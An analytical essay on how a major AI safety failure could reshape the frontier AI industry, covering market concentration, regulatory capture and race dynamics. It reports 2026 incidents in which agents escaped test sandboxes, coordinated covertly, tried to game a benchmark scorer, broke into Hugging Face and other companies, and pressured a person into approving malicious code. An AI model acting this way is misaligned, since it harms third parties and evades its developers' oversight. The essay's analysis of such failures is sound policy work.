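# How a major safety failure at one AI developer could reshape the industry

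## What counts as a major safety failure, and the case of July 2026

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call them frontier developers, or labs. They sell similar products to overlapping customers, and each has to keep its own models from doing harm. If one of them fails badly at that, the others will be affected too, though it is not obvious how. Customers might switch to the largest firms. Rivals might drop precautions as they rush to win the failed company's business. The industry might become more careful, or carry on much as before. Several of these could happen together.

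Until July 2026, forecasters could argue only from other industries. That month, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. The damage was modest, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published long accounts of the incident. It is the closest thing yet to a real-world test of how a major safety failure at one developer could reshape the industry.

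### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open access to the internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that went on sale the same month.

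Some of the tasks had no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were supposed to work alone, but when they got stuck on these tasks, they found a way to leave each other messages through an internal software service, and then a way to reach the internet. They turned to Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find material related to the benchmark.

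The accounts differ slightly on what the agents were after there. OpenAI said they were looking for answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Either way, the effort gained the agents nothing, because they were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform. Nobody had told them to attack a third party, and no outsider had hijacked them.

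The attack's start date depends on which event counts as the start. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, were using an account on another company's service by 9 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and compromised Hugging Face's own systems between 11 and 13 July. METR also dates the start of the attack proper to 11 July, which is the date to use.

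By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Forlini, drawing on Hugging Face's later postmortem, reports that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

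Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how an autonomous AI system broke in over a weekend and how the company shut it out, and acknowledged that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, agents set off an alarm at OpenAI by tampering with its internal systems, in activity separate from the Hugging Face attack. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

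Nine days passed between the first compromise of Hugging Face and OpenAI recognising that the agents were its own, and four of those came after Hugging Face had gone public. The warning signs began on 26 May, when agents first obtained forbidden internet access in a different training run. An internal team noticed some of this at around the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed the internal service they were misusing, OpenAI took it offline and closed the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response. That concession matters for any forecast because customers and legislators judge an accident preceded by eight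 weeks of warnings differently from one that was unforeseeable.

Only part of this record has outside support. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to draw on. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at around $400,000. Their work supports the figures for agents and messages, but not the account of the missed alerts, because the terms of the inquiry excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the adequacy of the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had influenced some of its drafting decisions. The main evidence for the period before detection is therefore OpenAI's own account,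 which is somewhat more credible because it embarrasses the company.

### What came out afterwards

The effect of the OpenAI incident on rivals is harder to judge because one of them soon disclosed incidents of its own. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had got into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported four incidents, all in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. One model uploaded malicious software to a public package registry. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

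These cases differ from OpenAI's in ways that partly favour Anthropic. Its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic also stressed that each case involved a single copy of the model, with no coordination and no attempt at concealment. But when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The mistaken setup explains how the model reached the target, but it doesn't fully explain why it kept attacking.

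Meta followed with its own disclosure on 6 August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Irregular, a security firm hired by Meta, had mistakenly given a model internet access through a misconfiguration, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved in its own trials. One agent had invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. Google was last, with a case reported by 19 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed the lapse, like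 Meta's, to a testing partner's misconfiguration.

OpenAI's own list grew in the meantime, though not always through its own disclosures. In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had written thousands of posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000. OpenAI replied that it had treated the episode as a research finding about misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer neither authorised nor wanted, and not as a security incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carries a statement in which the company added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such things. This was true, although it was also convenient for OpenAI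 to say once the episode had been exposed.

OpenAI then published a disclosure page, which by mid-October listed 19 incidents, most of which dated from May or June and came to light months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model got past the access controls of a government website and took 24 years of hospital-bed data. In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and the authorities heard about it in September. By 26 September, OpenAI had sent warnings to more than 100 organisations. A warning does not prove a hack, since OpenAI also writes to organisations when it cannot tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations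 receive warnings*).

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the developers, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents, and OpenAI was combing through about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, made a similar argument in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026), saying that many firms would never report the lesser cases. He has an obvious interest in this argument, but there is independent support for the broader point. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

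### Which events count

A major safety failure is serious harm or loss of control that investigators can trace to one developer's model or safeguards, and that is public enough to force customers, rivals and governments to respond. The July break-in qualifies only narrowly, as a loss of control, because the harm alone was not serious enough. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the break-in required an emergency response from Hugging Face's security team but did no major damage to the company's systems or customers.

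The definition excludes ordinary outages, data breaches and financial collapses, though they could have similar effects on market shares. In an ordinary outage, the service stops and customers lose some hours of work, but the model has done nothing it shouldn't, and a backup supplier solves the problem. In a data breach, an intruder steals information from a company, and the fault lies in the company's security. Hugging Face suffered a data breach in July, but the same event was a safety failure for OpenAI because the intruder was OpenAI's own product. In a financial collapse, the firm runs out of money, and customers leave because it will soon be unable to serve them, however sound its models are. Any of the three can accompany a safety failure or follow from one. As evidence about safety failures, however, they are only analogies, because each lacks an important feature, usually the suspicion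 that rivals' products would fail in the same way.

It is also hard to decide whether to count incidents individually or together. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's page would not qualify as major failures on their own, but nineteen of them together, with a government portal among the targets, may hurt the company's standing more than the Hugging Face attack did. Other disclosures keep coming out after 21 July, so a forecaster who uses that date as the dividing line won't get a clean before-and-after comparison.

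### What the consequences depend on

Two failures can both meet the definition and lead to quite different places. Four features seem to do most of the work.

Severity is the obvious criterion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The July 2026 incident was far less severe. Its aftermath is decent evidence about the next incident of similar size but rather weak evidence about a catastrophe, because courts, legislatures and insurers tend not to respond in proportion to the harm. They may do very little until the harm passes some threshold, and then do a great deal.

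The political effect of a failure also depends on who was hurt and how visible they are. Hugging Face is a technology company that recovered within days, and in OpenAI's own announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. There is a lawsuit over the hack, but there were no patients or bereaved families to testify, and it is hard to build a public campaign around a compromised server. An agent that corrupted hospital records might cause far more political trouble even if it did less technical damage.

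How a safety failure affects rivals depends mostly on whether its cause is specific to the failed firm or shared across the industry. Economists who study corporate disasters distinguish a competitive effect, in which rivals gain the failed firm's customers, from a contagion effect, in which rivals lose because customers, investors or regulators now think worse of the whole industry. Both can happen at once, and observers see only the net effect. The competitive effect should be larger if only one developer's models behave badly, because customers can solve the problem by switching supplier. They can't do that if every developer's models behave badly.

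The summer's evidence is mixed on this point. The unheeded warnings and the hundreds of agents working together were particular to OpenAI, but the underlying behaviour was not. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and says it occurs in every current frontier model. Anthropic, Meta and Google had each relied on outside contractors to build or run tests, and in each case the arrangement left a model online by mistake. A customer who read only the July headlines could reasonably have blamed OpenAI. Later news had made that harder to justify by late September, but customers may not have followed it.

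The last consideration is how the failure becomes public. A firm that reports its own failure can hope for some credit, whereas one exposed by a journalist or a victim has to answer for both the failure and its silence. The July case had elements of both. Hugging Face revealed the break-in, and OpenAI named itself five days later, though no one had publicly accused it. OpenAI probably could not have stayed anonymous for long. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports Delangue's later statement that Hugging Face had already suspected a frontier lab, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. In the wiki affair, by contrast, others exposed the failure.

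Even when a developer voluntarily admits a safety failure, the admission can look self-serving. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observed that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. If he is right, this kind of failure may not cost the developer money, as safety failures are usually assumed to do. Unlike a plane crash, which does the manufacturer no good, a breach of another company's defences by a developer's agents also demonstrates what its product can do.

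### The market that a failure would hit

Training a frontier AI model costs so much that only a few companies attempt it, and the firms that disclosed incidents over the summer make up much of that group. Customers are concentrated too. A good part of the revenue comes from businesses that build a model into their own software, so a few large buyers can shift a noticeable share of sales by changing supplier. Governments can also restrict supply. The launch of GPT-5.6 had already slipped at the US government's request, and in June Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models for a time.

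Open-weight models are cheaper than the leading models, and anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own machines. A failure at one company cannot cut off the supply of a model that thousands of users already hold. After the attack on Hugging Face, its engineers first tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial models, which later turned out to be Anthropic's. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the material looked like hacking, so the engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the job on their own hardware. One lab's failure therefore moved some business from a second lab to an open-weight rival because of the second lab's precautions. This suggests that customers may not always move from a careless developer to a careful one, though it is only one case, and a company that hosts open models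 for a living was always likely to use one.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the usual measure of market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. In a hypothetical market where four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the firm with 30% then loses ten percentage points after a safety failure, the effect on the index depends on which firm gains them. The index rises to 3,400 if the leader gains all ten, but falls to 2,800 if the smallest firm does.

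In general, when *d* points of share move from a firm that held *a* to a firm that held *b*, the index changes by 2*d*(*b* − *a* + *d*). It rises only if the firm that gains was already bigger than the failed firm is after its losses. When the market leader fails, losing customers will therefore often make the market less concentrated, at least at first. In the invented market, if ten points moved from the leader to the runner-up, the two firms would swap places and the index would not change. A loss of customers is thus poor evidence that the market has consolidated.

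The index also misses some use of open-weight models, because it counts sales and a business that downloads one of these models may pay the developer nothing. Sales could become more concentrated among a few labs even as actual use became less concentrated.

### Four outcomes, and what would count as each

The forecasts need tests that a later observer could apply. A year after the failure is a reasonable time to apply them, because that is long enough for contracts to come up for renewal and short enough that the failure might have caused any changes.

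Consolidation means that the largest surviving firms gain market share. A rise of more than 100 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be a fair threshold, since the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treated that change as significant in an already concentrated market. To exclude growth that the leaders would have had anyway, the rise should also have some visible link to the failure, such as customers who give it as their reason for leaving, or smaller developers that close or sell themselves because they cannot meet the new safety demands.

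A race to the bottom happens when each firm cuts its safety effort because it expects its rivals to do the same, leaving all of them less safe. Evidence of one would include a rival shortening its tests, withdrawing a published commitment or invoking a competitor clause. Such clauses, found in some developers' safety policies, let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. One developer taking any of these steps would be a warning of a race to the bottom, which would be under way if two or more did so and cited each other as the reason. Faster releases alone would not be enough evidence, because a developer may simply have become quicker at testing.

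Safety norms harden when several developers start taking a precaution and come to expect it of one another, whether or not a law requires it. Promising a precaution is easy in the weeks after a scandal, so the test is whether developers stick to it the first time it puts them at a real disadvantage, such as when they have to delay a launch while a competitor goes ahead. Regular disclosure of incidents is an obvious candidate for such a norm after the summer of 2026. It meets the test if developers are still publishing embarrassing cases once the press has lost interest.

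Little change means that market shares, release schedules and precautions a year later are about where earlier trends would have put them. This outcome is the hardest to establish, because the industry is always changing and nobody can observe the path it would otherwise have taken. It could also hold for the market but not for safety norms, if customers stayed with their current developers while testing practice changed a good deal. The other outcomes can also occur together. Stricter norms might raise costs that only the biggest firms can bear, which would push the market towards consolidation, and developers could publish more about their incidents while spending less time on the tests that would prevent them. Because the four outcomes can overlap, a forecaster should give each its own probability, and these need not add up to 100%.

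## The case that the market would consolidate toward incumbents

One argument for consolidation is that nervous customers would choose large, familiar developers after a public failure anywhere in the industry. A business that builds an AI model into its own software can see very little of how the developer tests it, but whoever signs the contract has to defend the choice to a board or an insurer. That is easier to do for a large, familiar developer than for a small one, whether or not its models are any safer.

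Legislators might respond to the failure by requiring audits, stronger security and incident reports, which would raise developers' costs. Much of that work costs about the same however many customers a developer has, because auditors examine the model itself. A small firm has less revenue to pay for it.

Regulators might also prefer a market with few firms, since an agency with a few dozen specialists could follow four developers closely but not forty. People who fear this point to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled routes and fares for US airlines. The board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the board's job included deciding who could enter the market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's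 chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes copying a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks whether aircraft are safe. A safety agency doesn't have to decide whether the market has room for another competitor, although a slow or expensive approval process could still keep one out.

In the last step, stronger firms buy weakened ones. A developer that loses customers must still pay for the computing power it has contracted to use, and a rival with cash can acquire its staff and customers cheaply. Competition authorities might object, but US merger law recognises a "failing firm" defence. This can allow an otherwise unlawful purchase if the target can neither pay its debts nor reorganise in bankruptcy, and has tried to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition.

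The AI industry has produced little evidence on this last step so far. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, lists reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, about six weeks after the break-in. But Hugging Face was the victim of that failure, and the price does not suggest that it was in distress.

### How much a fixed cost matters

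Suppose new safety rules cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. That is half the annual revenue of a $100 million firm and 0.5% of the revenue of a $10 billion one, measuring both firms by yearly sales. The bigger firm could cover the cost with a price rise that few customers would notice, while the smaller one would need new funding or a buyer.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI developer can afford, however, because investors pay most of its bills. Nolan relays a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and was trying to raise $7.4 billion. At that pace, a $50 million burden would take about two-fifths of its yearly revenue but less than 1% of the new funding. A cost of that size would not close DeepSeek, but it could close a lab whose investors already had doubts, and a failure elsewhere in the industry might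 cause those doubts.

Delay could hurt small firms more than fees do. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has warned that a federal agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Google can rely on its other businesses while it waits, but a company with one flagship model can't, and rivals may have overtaken that model by the time it is approved.

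Kahn doubts that regulatory burdens decide how many firms survive. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though big chains probably find compliance easier. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so Kahn's other example, the car industry, is more useful. It is fairly concentrated, and Kahn argues that regulation is not the main reason. The same may be true of AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps most firms out.

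### What buyers did when Europe's data law arrived

There is little direct evidence that AI customers reward safety. Anthropic has more reason than most to look for such evidence, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a strong claim only about recruits, saying that many joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei says the same sometimes happens with customers.

Better measurements exist for websites. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what firms may do with personal data, became enforceable on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement. These vendors handle visitors' data, so using each one now carried some legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, examined which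 vendors the sites kept. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which vendors each home page contacted. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a drop of about 15%. Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6%, so the rise came from those two companies and not from larger vendors in general.

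These findings support the claim about nervous customers much better than the claim about fixed costs. Compliance costs could hardly have driven vendors out of business within a week. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and when legal risk rose, they kept the well-known ones.

The effect also faded. By the end of 2018 the average site was using about as many vendors as before, and the concentration index for the whole market was within 1% of its starting level. Advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6% more concentrated. Audience measurement and social media, both highly concentrated to begin with, rose by 239 and 161 points in the first week, which would have met the 100-point test for consolidation. By December both had fallen below their starting levels.

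Johnson and colleagues put less trust in these later figures because they had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law, and vendor use had been growing before it took effect. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was lower than they had feared. If AI buyers behave similarly, a rush to the largest developers in the month after a failure may fade within a year unless regulators or further incidents keep up the pressure. The rush might also be smaller, because a company that has built its daily work around one model will need a stronger reason to replace it than a website needs to remove one of 14 vendors from a page.

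### Why it matters which firm fails

In a market where four developers hold 40, 35, 15 and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 1,225 + 225 + 100 = 3,150. In the table below, customers who leave a failed firm move to the other firms in proportion to those firms' existing shares.

| Event | Shares afterwards (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 40, 35, 15, 10 | 3,150 |
| The 10% firm collapses | 44.4, 38.9, 16.7 | 3,765 |
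| The 40% firm loses a quarter of its share | 30, 40.8, 17.5, 11.7 | 3,010 |
| The 40% firm loses half its share | 20, 46.7, 20, 13.3 | 3,156 |
| The 40% firm vanishes | 58.3, 25, 16.7 | 4,306 |

The collapse of the smallest firm raises the index by more than 600 points. If the leader loses market share instead, the index falls at first. It returns to its starting level once the leader has lost about half its share, and rises more than 100 points above that level only after the leader has lost about 23 of its 40 percentage points.

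Those figures assume that departing customers spread out among rivals, which the websites in the GDPR study did not do. If everyone who left the leader went to the runner-up, the index would reach 3,250 after the leader lost ten points of market share and 3,750 after it lost twenty. So a failure at the leading developer could consolidate the market without destroying that developer, but only if one rival gained nearly all of the lost business.

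A failure could also consolidate the market indirectly, through new rules. Suppose the leader loses a quarter of its share, which lowers the index to 3,010, and the rules passed in response then drive out the smallest developer. If that firm's customers spread out in the same way as those who left the leader, the index rises to about 3,680, which is higher than before the failure.

The 2026 incidents involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which are all incumbents, not the reckless newcomer that people who expect consolidation often imagine failing. Large developers run the most capable models and the most agents, so they also have the most chances to fail. A forecast of consolidation therefore has to rest mainly on what governments do afterwards, or on buyers flocking to a single rival. There is some evidence on both, from drug companies after safety laws became stricter and from crypto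 exchanges after collapses in that industry.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Few people present the whole argument as a forecast. Most who say that safety rules help incumbents are accusing the large labs of wanting that result. They usually call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Adamson and Madhani (2025) describe his speech as a rebuke to European regulation. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quotes the remark with approval and accuses the big AI companies of trying to stop newer companies from following them. Harrison invests in young technology companies,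 so he also has an interest in the matter.

While still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The accusation gained force in June 2026, when Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* objected that only wealthy companies could afford such tests.

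Critics who want more regulation have similar suspicions. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports rules for AI but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's September proposal for an industry slowdown came from the company then winning the race, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had welcomed it. The labs have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse. Sacks would respond to regulatory capture with fewer rules, whereas these writers would keep the rules but not let the labs write them.

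Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic asks for rules that apply to companies like itself. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, cites SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He also argues that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing.

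The history of SB 53 gives Amodei some support. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, both to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Labs may also hold back for fear of being accused of stifling competition. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to do that "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

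The June 2026 plan is harder to defend on these grounds. It would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer's revenue. Startups that build products on other companies' models wouldn't be covered, but a new lab that trains a frontier model on investors' money would be, and that is the kind of company that could make this market less concentrated. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but a rule proposed in good faith can still shut out a competitor.

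### The open-weight exit

In the scenario so far, customers who leave one developer all go to another lab that sells access to its models, but they could also turn to open-weight models. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial lead.

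Some demanding customers have already switched to open-weight models. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters used to review documents with Anthropic's Claude and now uses a model it built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has invested in, built its newest model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Price, control and performance seem to explain these decisions better than any safety failure.

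Among the AI-buying businesses that the payments company Ramp tracks, few still pay for platforms that give access to open-weight and Chinese models, though the share rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and that new buyers were still choosing the established American labs.

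Suppose that the 10% firm in the example collapsed and all its customers switched to free models on their own machines. The other three firms would then hold 44.4%, 38.9% and 16.7% of the remaining paid sales. The index would rise to 3,765, the same as if those firms had won the customers, even though they had gained none. Anyone using the index to test for consolidation should therefore check whether the incumbents' own sales grew.

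Large companies have some control over the switch to open-weight models, because many businesses would rather pay someone else to run the models for them. According to a report that Nolan cites, Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi K3, and wants up to 30% of the revenue. A customer that left a lab after a safety failure could therefore end up paying a much larger company than the one it left. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would also give a large company control of a main distribution point for open models.

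Safety rules could further limit open-weight models as an alternative to the incumbents. Amodei's June plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply with a reversal by switching the model off, but an open-weight developer can't recall the copies. Regulators might therefore demand much stronger proof of safety before allowing open release, or refuse it altogether. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. How legislators handled the recall problem would probably affect market concentration more than the price of an audit would.

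## The case that rivals would race with fewer precautions

Consolidation would depend mostly on buyers and governments, but a race to the bottom would depend on what other developers think a competitor's failure means for them. A developer that has just failed badly will probably stop some of its work to find out what went wrong. Its customers may be willing to switch, and a rival that launches a better model in those months could take the technical lead as well as the sales. The rival therefore has more to lose from an extra month of safety testing than it did before the failure.

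OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes repairs that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to release, and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI says its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power behind the work it monitors, which a competitor without such monitoring could use for something else. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a further pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has a reason to stress this disadvantage, because it is asking for rules that would bind its rivals too.

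A failure that costs less than rivals expected could also lead them to take fewer precautions. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 5% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $5 billion. Its expected loss is $250 million a year, and it would pay up to that much to remove the risk. If a competitor then has such an incident and loses only $1 billion, and the developer lowers its own cost estimate to match, its expected loss falls to $50 million a year. But the incident might also persuade the developer that these failures are more common. If it raised its estimate of the chance to 25% a year, its expected loss would return to $250 million. The failure therefore weakens precautions only if it lowers rivals' estimate of the cost by a larger factor than it raises their estimate of the chance. This calculation leaves out any harm to other people that the developer would not have to pay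 for.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how far competition could reduce precautions. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

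A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, in which case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss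 balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*.

With *µ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, so a market that consolidated after a failure might race less. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at *µ* = 4 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

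"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can either raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the teams are to one another and how much skill affects who wins.

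The model assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas real AI developers release new systems every few months and the runner-up keeps selling. The model's percentages are therefore useless as forecasts, but it shows the direction of each factor's effect.

### What happens when one of two developers pauses

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from doing so. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut safety and overtake.

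Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.9, developer B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. A's lead is 0.4, so its safety is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper doesn't model pauses, but a pause can be treated as a loss of capability relative to the rival.

| Event | A | B | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
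| A pauses and loses 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| A pauses and loses 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| B pauses and loses 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |

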